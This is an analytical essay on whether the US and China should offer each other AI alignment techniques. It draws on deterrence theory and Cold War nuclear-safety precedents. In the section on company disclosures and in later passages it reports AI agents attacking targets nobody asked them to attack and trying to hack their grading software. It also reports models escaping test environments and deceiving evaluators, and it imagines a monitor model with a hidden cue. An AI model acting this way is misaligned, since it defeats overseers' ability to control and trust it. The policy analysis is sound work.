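There is little historical evidence that states sabotage each other out of fear of accidents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. In these cases, the saboteurs mainly feared that the weapons would work. A state that feared an accident would also have to consider whether its sabotage might cause one, for instance by damaging the monitoring software that kept an AI system in check.

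*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes MAIM on other grounds, arguing that deterrence through sabotage could lead to military escalation and may not last. If states protect their AI projects well enough to make cyberattacks and covert sabotage useless, the only remaining threat is a missile strike, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable. An admission of fear might have more effect then, since a government would want a strong justification for firing missiles at a data centre, and a rival's admission that it can't control its own systems would help provide one.

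An offer might also make MAIM more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of what the other is doing. A rival that knows which tests the sender runs, and has used them on its own models, can better judge whether the sender's next project is dangerous. Without that knowledge, a worried government may overestimate the danger. A rival that fears an accident can also ask the sender for more information, which is less drastic than sabotage.

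### Why an uncontrolled danger can deter

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a danger can deter people even when nobody fully controls it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he pointed out that if a leader threatens to start a nuclear war over a distant city, his opponent may not believe him, because the war would destroy the leader's own country. But the leader can do something that merely makes war more likely, such as sending troops into a confused confrontation where a mistake could start one. His opponent then has only to believe that he will accept some risk. Schelling later compared this to two people in a rowing boat. A threat to tip the boat over and drown both of them is hard to believe, but one of them can credibly threaten the other by rocking it, which only risks tipping it over.

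The argument applies to AI fairly easily. The president who won't use a system with a 15% chance of disaster, because he would gain 10 from using it and lose 100 in a disaster, might still deploy a few agents with less supervision than usual and accept a 3% risk. If the rival would also lose 100 in the disaster but only 2 by backing down, it should back down, since its expected loss from standing firm is 3. The president's distrust of his own systems helps him here because it convinces the rival that the risk is real.

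Schelling's argument has conditions that AI may not meet. The accident has to threaten the rival, as a swarm of agents loose on the internet might but a chemical leak in Ohio would not. The sender must also be able to reduce the risk once the rival gives way, or the rival gains nothing by doing so. A government can recall troops and resume supervising its agents, but it can't recall agents that have already escaped.

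A government that asks its rival to help prevent accidents will also find it harder to threaten one later. The rival learns from the offer that the danger is real, which makes a risky deployment more frightening, but also that the sender is keen to avoid that danger, which makes such a deployment less likely. Which effect matters more probably depends on how desperate the sender is in the crisis, and the rival can learn little about that from an offer made in peacetime.

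Schelling's argument is a good reply to the claim that admitting fear always weakens a state, but it gives a state little reason to offer a rival alignment techniques. A state that wanted to frighten its rival with uncontrolled AI would do better to publish its accident reports and keep its alignment techniques to itself.

### What American companies have already admitted

American companies have published some of their accident reports. The most serious concerned the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei wrote that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations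 during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported Anthropic's own disclosure, which involved badly configured evaluations.

Amodei gave two reasons for his alarm. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He said this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

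He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In the same essay he called for blocking chip sales to China, so he wanted both to coordinate with Beijing and to stay ahead of it. In his November essay he kept both aims and suggested legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable.

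Other people in the industry were blunter. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, said people developing advanced AI seriously believed it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said progress "should be slower".

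Advocates of sharing can therefore reply that an offer would admit nothing new. If Beijing already thinks there is a 90% chance that American developers fear their systems, an offer would raise this only to 97%. But this reply depends on Beijing believing the companies' warnings. Those warnings are not very good evidence, because executives may gain from making their products sound powerful or from regulations that burden competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

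The incident disclosures are better evidence because they embarrass the companies that make them and because outsiders can check some of them. Hugging Face, which escaped American agents attacked in July, investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, according to the Straits Times. Beijing therefore doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's account of the attack.

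However, the US government may not share the companies' concerns. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that President Trump blamed the concerns on "very negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Other American officials have seemed more worried. Bessent wanted to discuss runaway agents with China, and the White House has agreed to a channel for AI incidents. Chinese analysts could reasonably be unsure how afraid Washington is.

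An official offer would reduce that uncertainty, so for the US government the calculation with a prior of 0.4 may be more accurate than the one with 0.9. The government's fear also matters most for deterrence, because the president and his officials would decide whether to use AI in a war. Altman's opinion of his models would matter to that decision only if the president shared it. The reply that fear is already public therefore works well for a company that publishes its methods, but less well for a president who offers them to Xi Jinping.

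Sharing a technique may also reveal more than a public warning, because a set of monitoring tools would show China which kinds of AI escape the Americans are trying hardest to prevent.

### What Beijing believes about the danger

The message also depends on how dangerous the receiver thinks AI is. *China is scared of AI*, by the China analyst Kyle Chan (2026), argues that Chinese leaders worry less than Americans about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they think AI development won't take off for a long time. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that discuss Tiananmen Square, and technology that could help a mass movement topple the Communist Party.

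If Chan is right, an American offer could puzzle Beijing, because a government that thinks the takeoff is far away may not understand why another government is so concerned about it. Beijing may decide that American AI is further ahead than it had thought, which would work against the offer's aim of lowering tensions. Or it may doubt the fear is sincere and look for another motive. Chan thinks the two countries should start by each acknowledging how the other sees the risks.

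Official Chinese documents suggest more concern than this. TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body, publishes the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the Straits Times, the first version, from 2024, said future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle about preventing loss of control.

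TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, goes further in its preface. It describes AI as already showing signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and it calls for vigilance about whether the technology will outrun people's ability to predict and control it. This is close to Amodei's first reason for alarm, published two days earlier. Poe Zhao, the founder of the research outlet Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the framework also mentions models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments.

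The framework doesn't refute Chan, though, because a government can list a danger in its official documents without being very afraid of it. Zhao points out that the framework is guidance without legal force. Its Chinese text also gives about three pages to the risks inherent in AI and six to the risks of using it, so the subjects that Chan says Beijing cares about may still get more attention. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

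Chinese officials' actions are probably better evidence than their publications. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that ran another version of the Straits Times article, reported that a policy issued in May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' misbehaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. These steps are expensive for Chinese companies trying to catch up with American ones, so Beijing is probably serious about them. However, they concern agents that exist now, and a government could support all of them while thinking that superhuman AI was decades away.

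The Chinese government also follows American failures closely. Chan says that Chinese state media covered the Hugging Face attack widely, and that a senior official at the internet regulator cited American breakouts when warning of "extreme loss of control". The regulator and the state media have some interest in making American companies look reckless, but they have also made it hard for anyone in the Chinese government not to know that American developers have a problem.

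A Chinese official who thinks that AI is dangerous but governable may see an American admission of fear as a sign of poor management. China makes companies register public-facing models and test them before release, while the United States relies more on voluntary commitments, so an offer of alignment techniques might seem a little presumptuous. But the official might be overconfident. Zhao notes that Chinese rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory during development, which is when a model may first learn to deceive. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

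If Chinese officials think their own systems have the same problem, an American admission would embarrass the United States less and give China less to exploit. They would have little reason to sabotage an American laboratory over a weakness they shared, though they could still either slow down or race. They might also consider making their own offer, which would probably reveal more fear than an American one, because the leaders of Chinese AI companies have said much less about such fears. Using the probabilities above, an American analyst who saw only a 10% chance that China feared its own AI would raise this to 32% after an offer from Beijing.

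## The view that an offer is a manoeuvre

An exploitative state can also have reasons to offer alignment techniques. Chinese analysts might suspect that Washington wants to slow China down, plant a hidden weakness, learn about Chinese systems, set standards that favour American companies, or win public credit for an offer it expects Beijing to refuse. American analysts could suspect Beijing of similar motives.

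Suspicion can be justified even if none of these motives is likely by itself. If each of the five independently led an exploitative state to make an offer 10% of the time, the state would make an offer 41% of the time, close to the 0.4 in the earlier example. If the figure for each motive were 20%, the state would make an offer 67% of the time, and the receiver in that example would raise its probability that the sender was benign only from 0.3 to 0.34.

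### What Beijing has said

In July 2026 Xi spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. 聯合新聞網's *習近平出席WAIC* (2026) reported that he called for AI to remain under human control and, in the same part of the speech, objected to how some countries invoke national security over AI. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column by Catherine Thorbecke, translates his objections as "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". 世界新聞網's *暗批美國？習近平WAIC大會致詞* (2026) reported that many observers took this as veiled criticism of the United States. Xi evidently sees no contradiction between worrying about loss of control and suspecting that another country uses safety as a pretext.

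Thorbecke also reports that Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), the account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. She traces the worry to the blacklists and export controls that Washington has justified on national security grounds. This is probably the best argument for Chinese suspicion, because it rests on things the United States has already done.

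The angriest Chinese statements came in mid-September, after Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. The state newspaper China Daily called the American executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to CNA's version of the Straits Times article on China and loss of control. Global Times wrote of a "Cold War playbook", and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering".

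Two weeks later, after Xi's visit to Washington, Guo called the official AI dialogue an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The earlier complaints were about a plan that Americans had drawn up without China, whereas the dialogue gave Beijing a say, though Guo may simply have been more polite about something Xi had just agreed to. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

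### Slowing the rival down

Wu Xinbo, who heads the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, said in September that the United States was proposing AI talks as another way to delay Chinese AI and that China therefore had to be "very careful", according to 聯合新聞網. He also thought the two countries needed to discuss the risks.

Alignment techniques can slow a developer down, because tests delay releases and monitoring takes computing power and staff. If both countries accept the same three-month delay, the gap between them stays the same, which suits the country in front. Chan points out that Chinese companies are trying to move faster to close that gap. Some techniques also burden smaller companies more. A monitoring programme that needs 100 engineers would take a fifth of the engineers at a company with 500, but only a fiftieth at a company with 5,000.

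A state can't slow its rival just by publishing a method, because the rival can ignore it. The state has to attach a condition, for example that China may have the tests only if it promises not to release any model that fails them. The state could attach such a condition to a private transfer, a joint programme or a public proposal.

An unconditional offer would therefore be good evidence against this motive, as would evidence that the United States had already accepted the same delays for its own strongest models. Wu said he had seen no sign of the Americans slowing down. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the Trump administration rejected Amodei's proposal and said the United States couldn't slow down because China wasn't, which makes a government plot to slow both countries hard to believe. But if the same administration later offered China techniques on condition that China slowed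 down, it would be asking China to do what it had refused to do itself, and Beijing would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Planting a hidden weakness

The second worry is that the technique is a trap. A monitoring tool might ignore certain behaviour, or send data back to the country that supplied it. Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that in August a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster accused Anthropic's Claude of covert monitoring and of sending website domains without authorisation. A Chinese official who believed this would probably not let an American tool monitor China's most advanced models. Pakistani officials had similar suspicions about American offers of nuclear safety technology, as Soviet officials did about American offers of defensive technology.

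How easily the receiver can check for a trap depends on what it gets. If the sender publishes a method, Chinese engineers can read it and write their own code. If the sender supplies finished software, they have to take it apart, which is slow, though access to the source code helps a lot. A trained model that monitors other models is the hardest to check, because nobody has a reliable way to tell from its billions of numbers whether it will fail to report problems when it meets a secret cue. Chinese developers promote open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because security teams can inspect them, as The Straits Times notes. Inspection would make a hidden cue harder to use, but the inspectors might still miss it.

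Even a published method could have a blind spot that the sender knows about and doesn't mention. This would be a risky trick, because researchers in any country might find the flaw, and the sender's own companies might adopt the method too.

The best evidence against sabotage would be that the sender uses the same tool on its own most dangerous systems. A suspicious receiver could still suspect that the sender keeps a repaired version for itself, so the receiver would want to see the tool in use, or at least compare the code.

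A state that fears an AI system could escape from its rival's laboratories has little reason to sabotage the rival's monitoring. So an offer that convinces Beijing that Washington has this fear should also make Beijing less worried about hidden weaknesses in the techniques, though it doesn't rule out the other motives.

### Learning about the rival's systems

Some Americans have given evidence for this suspicion. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. In July 2026 she told an audience in San Francisco that talking to Chinese officials was how the United States got "visibility" into China's successes and failures in AI. According to Chow, she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's "vulnerabilities, much less how to exploit it".

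Chu was defending talks, and she was speaking to Americans who might think them a waste of time. She no longer spoke for the government, and she was discussing dialogue in general, not alignment techniques. But a Chinese official could reasonably think that serving American officials agree with her but are more discreet.

Thorbecke wants visibility too, for a friendlier reason. She thinks each country needs to know what the other fears and how it is responding, so that suspicion doesn't become an excuse to race. But the information is the same in both cases. Suppose Chinese engineers ask how to adapt an American deception test to a model that keeps beating it. The Americans then know the model can deceive its testers, and can use that to help or to plan an attack.

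The sender learns a lot from joint research, access to the rival's models, and technical support for software it has supplied, but very little from publishing a paper. It could weaken this suspicion by handing over a method without asking for test results, or by showing as much of its own work as it sees of the rival's. The two countries could also practise on a model they built for the purpose, so that neither has to expose a system it uses.

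### Setting the standards

A safety test can become a standard, and a standard can favour the companies whose products its authors had in mind. If an American evaluation required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release, OpenAI could switch off access to its own model, but a company that had let people download its model couldn't get the copies back. Chinese companies rely much more on open-weight releases, so a rule like this would mostly affect them. According to Trivium China Podcast, about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese models, so the commercial stakes are large.

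The rule might still be a good one, because an open-weight model that turns out to be dangerous is hard to recall. This makes the motive difficult to identify, since a sincere safety expert and a cynical trade negotiator could propose the same test.

Chinese writers often discuss who sets AI standards. In a commentary on 1 October, Yuyuan Tantian argued that if the United States led the writing of global AI standards without China, other countries would be reluctant to accept them. It also noted that the two countries classify risks differently, and that Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". Whoever defines a serious risk also influences which techniques people need. Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, wrote in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that countries should avoid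 turning technical and safety standards into weapons for rival blocs.

In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). If Beijing means this, it would rather help write a test than receive a finished one.

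Publishing a technique openly does the most to rule out a hidden weakness, but it is also the best way to spread a standard, so it does nothing to rule out that motive. Evidence against the motive would have to come from how the sender treated changes to what it offered. Li thinks that China is ahead in governing algorithms, synthetic content and AI agents, and that the United States has experience deploying advanced models safely. An American offer that also adopted some Chinese methods would be hard to dismiss as an attempt to impose American rules.

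### Hoping for a refusal

A state can also make an offer because it expects its rival to say no. When the rival refuses, the state looks generous to its allies and the rival looks reckless. A public proposal suits this purpose best, particularly if it includes a condition the rival can't accept, such as American inspectors in Chinese laboratories. A private offer is nearly useless for this purpose unless the sender plans to leak the refusal.

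A receiver that refuses often makes this trick cheaper. In the earlier example, an exploitative sender would have lost 2 overall by making an offer. Suppose that it also gains 1 in public credit whenever the rival refuses. If the rival refuses with probability q, the exploitative sender expects

(1 − q) × (−2) + q × 1

This is positive once q is above two-thirds. Beyond that point exploitative states make offers as readily as benign ones, so the receiver can't learn anything from an offer. Its suspicion is then self-fulfilling, at least about how little an offer means.

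The most useful evidence of whether an offer is sincere is what the sender does before and after the refusal. A sincere sender would probably sound out the rival in private, name the people and money involved, accept a counter-proposal, and avoid starting an unrelated fight on the same day. The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026), a Reuters report, said that Washington had floated the idea of American and Chinese laboratories that "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Washington also wanted to use the talks to complain that Chinese companies were copying American models. It may have been sincere about both, but the complaint would have made the proposal easier for Beijing to refuse.

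### Distrust in Washington

The complaint about copying soon became formal. On 8 September three US agencies accused six firms of distillation. The agencies included the National Security Agency, and the firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to Lim and Kok. In June Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to help create Kimi K3.

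聯合新聞網 reported that Yuyuan Tantian called the charges an encirclement of China's open-source AI. In its video, Yuyuan Tantian pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues described distillation in 2015 as a way to move knowledge from a large model to a smaller one, and objected to Anthropic's more recent phrase "distillation attack". Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't settle whether these firms had permission to use it on these models.

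Americans who believe the accusation will expect Chinese companies to use anything the United States shares to improve their own products, and will suspect that a Chinese offer of joint testing is a way to get closer to American models. Trump doesn't want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

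American analysts could also doubt that Chinese companies have much to offer. Thorbecke cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year. But Concordia found that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60% more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025. An offer from a Chinese university might therefore be more convincing than one from a Chinese company.

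If China offered alignment techniques through the World AI Cooperation Organization, Washington could suspect that Beijing wanted Chinese tests to become the default in developing countries, where Xi has promised to provide 5,000 training places. China led the organisation's creation, its headquarters are in Shanghai, and 29 states, including Russia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed up as founding members in July, according to 世界新聞網. Its founding agreement describes it as an independent body that promotes safe and fair AI. American officials would be more likely to trust the organisation if it adopted tests from outside China and let foreign experts rewrite Chinese ones.

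Some Americans are less wary. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists sharing AI research among the steps that might help both countries keep AI under human control. A Chinese analyst trying to interpret an American offer would have to decide whether it came from people like these or from people like Chu.

### When dismissal makes sense

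Some of the suspicion on both sides may be reactive devaluation, in which people rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. But even an unbiased receiver can dismiss a sincere offer. In the first example, a receiver with a prior of 5% ended up at odds of 2 to 19 that the sender was benign. That receiver should accept only if it would gain more than 9.5 times as much from a sincere offer as it would lose from a trick. With a prior of 30%, the gain would need to be only about 1.2 times the loss.

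The receiver can also reduce what it stands to lose. Suppose it would gain 10 from a sincere offer and lose 10 if it installed sabotaged software. With the 5% prior, it should refuse. If the sender publishes the method instead, the receiver might lose only 1 to a trick, in wasted engineering time. Its expected gain is then 0.95 and its expected loss 0.90, so it should narrowly accept, even though it still thinks the sender is probably hostile.

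A hostile sender's method may also work well. The technique has to be faulty only if the sender wants to plant a hidden weakness. A state that wants information, favourable standards or public credit can send something that works, and may gain more by doing so. Beijing could therefore use an American method without trusting Washington any more than before. According to Lim and Kok, Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, made a similar point about the American proposal for an incident alert system, which he thought required only that the two sides acknowledge shared vulnerabilities.

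Wang Yong, a professor at Peking University, is less hopeful that countries can cooperate amid general hostility. He told the news agency 中評社 in September that China and the United States would find it hard to build trust if Washington talked about safety while trying to contain Chinese AI on every front. Wang is probably right about trust, and Sun is probably right that some cooperation can do without it. Using a published test for deception doesn't require much trust, though joint work on an unreleased model does.

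If the offer was sincere, a receiver that dismisses it loses the technique and may have an accident it would have prevented. The sender may also misunderstand the refusal, especially if it comes without an explanation. American officials who know they meant well could conclude that Beijing doesn't care about safety, when Beijing was only worried about a trap. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, warns that without better information leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst", namely that the other is neglecting safety to win the race.

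## How nuclear rivals read past offers of safety and defensive technology

Since the early 1960s the United States has considered helping the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia make their nuclear weapons harder to steal, misuse or set off by accident. In the 1980s President Reagan also promised to share a missile defence system that did not yet exist.

Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* covers the first four cases. He argues that whether a transfer went ahead depended mostly on the technology. An official can pass on a simple idea in a speech. A complicated device is harder to share because engineers have to fit it to a particular warhead, and two countries can hardly do that together without revealing something about how their weapons work. Ding argues that such a transfer needs scientists on both sides who already know and trust each other.

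He doesn't try to establish what the receiving governments concluded about American motives, so any lesson about signalling is an inference from his cases. American records of these episodes are also fuller than Soviet, Chinese or Pakistani ones, so it's easier to see what Washington meant by an offer than how the other government interpreted it.

### Locks for Soviet weapons

In 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across Western Europe. Some weapons were on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. Partly in response, engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, developed permissive action links (PALs), which were at first fairly simple coded locks. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the American weapons in Europe.

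Soviet commanders might have had a similar problem, and an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed an American city. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, gave a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, about what the United States was doing to prevent accidental war, including the locks. Americans also raised the subject with Soviet scientists at a meeting in Chicago and through Pugwash, an international network working to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They seem to have shared the idea of the lock but not its design.

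Telling the Soviets about the locks cost almost nothing, but some American officials worried about what would happen if the Soviets used them. The Soviet Union kept many of its warheads apart from its missiles and bombers. If locks made Soviet leaders feel safe enough to put the warheads on the missiles, the weapons could be on higher alert than before. (This would be risk compensation, which also matters in races to build AI.)

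A United States planning a surprise attack would have wanted Soviet warheads kept in storage, where they couldn't be fired quickly. Telling Moscow about the locks could have made it more willing to take warheads out of storage, so sharing them would have hurt a United States planning an attack more than a peaceful one. This fits the earlier model, in which an offer can show benign intent only if the cost c is higher for an exploitative sender.

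But Soviet leaders could draw that conclusion only if they knew that Americans expected the locks to have this effect. The United States also had a strong selfish reason to share, since it wanted to prevent unauthorised launches whatever its own plans were. A careful Soviet analyst should probably have slightly lowered his estimate of the chance of an American surprise attack.

The speech also revealed that American officials had worried about who might use their own weapons. This did little to weaken American threats, because the bombs would still explode if the president ordered it, and the locks made it more certain that nobody else could give the order. The Americans had also started to fix the problem before they talked about it, so they revealed the weakness and the remedy together.

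The Soviets also had little reason to fear a trap. They received no American device that might have contained hidden parts, and they could build their own lock or ignore the suggestion.

Later evidence suggests that the Soviet Union did fit coded locks to its weapons, but it's unclear how much the American disclosures contributed. Soviet leaders distrusted their own officers at least as much as American leaders distrusted theirs, and may not have needed the advice. Relations improved in 1963, when the two countries set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The near-war over Cuba explains this better than McNaughton's remarks in Michigan.

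### China's requests for help

China's leaders were at first hostile to American offers of nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology under controls. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that Mao considered it imperialist propaganda. The Soviet Union was suspicious too, but soon answered with a similar programme.

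By 1982 China had quarrelled with Moscow and established relations with Washington. That year Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for American help with PALs. Agnew was sympathetic, having seen poorly guarded American weapons in Europe in 1960 and pushed for locks on them. He took the request to Washington, where the Energy Department refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, a decision Agnew thought very short-sighted.

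The legal argument was debatable, because the treaty forbids nuclear states to help non-nuclear states make weapons but counts any country that tested a bomb before 1967 as a nuclear state, and China had tested one in 1964. Chinese officials could reasonably have concluded that Washington simply didn't want to help, although there is no good record of what they concluded.

The Americans could also infer from the request that China probably didn't have good locks. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues concluded in a 1994 paper for the Energy Department that China kept its weapons safe mainly through strict procedures. Chinese warheads apparently lacked a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive inside is accidentally set off at one point. They also seemed to lack the newer explosives that are harder to set off. The Americans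 learned much of this by talking to Chinese weapons scientists, and Hecker responded by proposing to help them.

Five Americans went to Lop Nur in China in 1990, and according to Hecker the Chinese knew that only two of them were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three worked on foreign intelligence, and the Chinese let them in anyway. Hecker thinks they did so because Chinese scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories were organised and how they trained people, more than they wanted any particular secret. Each side apparently knew that the other was learning about it.

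This is some evidence that the three readings are compatible. Washington did use the visits to learn about Chinese weapons, as a suspicious Chinese official would have expected, but people like Hecker also sincerely wanted those weapons to be safer. The Chinese could decide that the visits were worthwhile without deciding which motive was the true one.

Both sides still feared revealing too much. By the 1990s American locks were more complicated and worked as part of the warhead, so a real transfer would have required China to describe its weapons and the United States to describe its locks. In 1994 Chinese scientists asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, and the Energy Department refused. That October, while Hecker and his colleagues visited China's weapons academy in Mianyang, the academy set off a nuclear test at Lop Nur that Hecker didn't know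 about at the time.

Hecker's Chinese hosts told him they were particularly interested in working on the safety and security of the weapons themselves, and he recommended doing so. But most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's possible links to missile and nuclear programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the work to preventing proliferation and tracking nuclear material.

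Even this narrower programme with the weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. A separate government panel, under Admiral David Jeremiah, agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American ones, and it warned against abandoning scientific contacts. According to Hecker, Congress ignored that warning. The Chinese government then broke off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

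Nobody proved that China had got the warhead designs through the exchanges between weapons scientists. But after the espionage, Americans who had seen the exchanges as a way to reduce danger saw them as an opening for spies, because a visit by a country's weapons scientists looks more like part of a theft when that country is stealing weapons secrets. The same could happen to an exchange of alignment techniques. If Washington shared an evaluation in March and caught a Chinese company stealing model weights in June, many Americans would think the evaluation had helped the thieves, even if the two were unrelated.

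### A signal that China asked for

When relations improved, the Americans tried to restart the laboratory programme. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, sent a letter expressing interest. General Qian Shaojun, who headed Chinese weapons research, wanted a new letter saying that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks tried several times in 2005 and 2006, but he could only get other officials to agree that the cooperation had been legal, not that it had benefited the United States.

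Qian's demand was partly personal. Hecker was told that many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and had begun to sneer at scientists they used to admire for building the bomb. A letter from Washington would have helped restore the scientists' reputations.

The demand was also a good test of whether the Americans were serious. The letter would have cost no money and revealed no secrets, but the Bush administration would have had to contradict a well-known report by a Republican who was by then running the US financial regulator. An administration that cared a lot about the cooperation might have accepted the embarrassment, so the refusal gave Qian some evidence that this one cared only a little. Brooks thought the Chinese should get over the past and look to the future.

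President Obama's administration wouldn't write the sentence either. China's weapons academy mostly stayed out of joint work, but work with civilian institutes continued. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, Americans helped China improve security at 11 facilities with large amounts of radioactive material. In 2016 the two countries opened a centre for nuclear security training near Beijing. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July.

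China refused to resume work on the most sensitive subject but accepted a lot of practical help from the United States, even though it had asked for an apology of sorts and not received one. Better fences and radiation detectors were useful to China whatever it thought of American motives.

### Pakistan and the fear of a kill switch

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that militants might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon, and they considered helping Pakistan with permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that Washington could use to disable their weapons, perhaps during a war with India. American officials also doubted that the law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would let them hand over the technology.

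Pakistan instead accepted simpler help worth about $100 million, including equipment for guarding nuclear sites and training for the people who worked there. Pakistani engineers could take apart equipment such as fences and night-vision goggles, which had no connection to warheads.

Ding's theory explains this outcome well, because the simple things were transferred and the complicated ones were not. The outcome also fits the view that receivers suspect a manoeuvre, but their suspicion depended on what was offered, since Pakistani officials willingly took Washington's money for guards but did not trust it to supply locks.

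Washington's fear for Pakistan's weapons gave it a reason to want a kill switch for them. Similarly, an American government that feared an AI escaping from Chinese laboratories would have little reason to weaken China's monitoring, but it might want to be able to shut the AI down. Beijing could therefore believe that Washington sincerely feared an accident and still refuse to install the American software.

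Pakistan was an American partner at the time, not a strategic rival, so the comparison is imperfect. But if a country receiving billions of dollars in American aid was this suspicious, China probably would be too.

### Warhead safety work with Russia

In December 1994 the United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement. It let their weapons scientists exchange unclassified technical information on keeping warheads safe, and the exchange lasted until 2007. Of Ding's cases, this exchange involved the most technical work between experts.

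Hecker and other American laboratory directors began visiting Russian weapons institutes in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. The institutes had little money, and Americans were afraid that someone would steal or sell nuclear material. Hecker found it easier to work with the Russians than with the Chinese because the Russians had a long record of weapons work and dealt with the Americans as equals. China had much more to learn, so Americans worried more about giving away knowledge.

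In this case, Americans were obviously afraid of Russian weakness. Moscow learned that Washington thought Russian nuclear sites were badly guarded, which Russian officials already knew, but it learned very little about whether Americans trusted their own warheads. If Washington offered Beijing monitoring tools and explained that it was worried about Chinese laboratories, Beijing might take the offer the same way, with some irritation.

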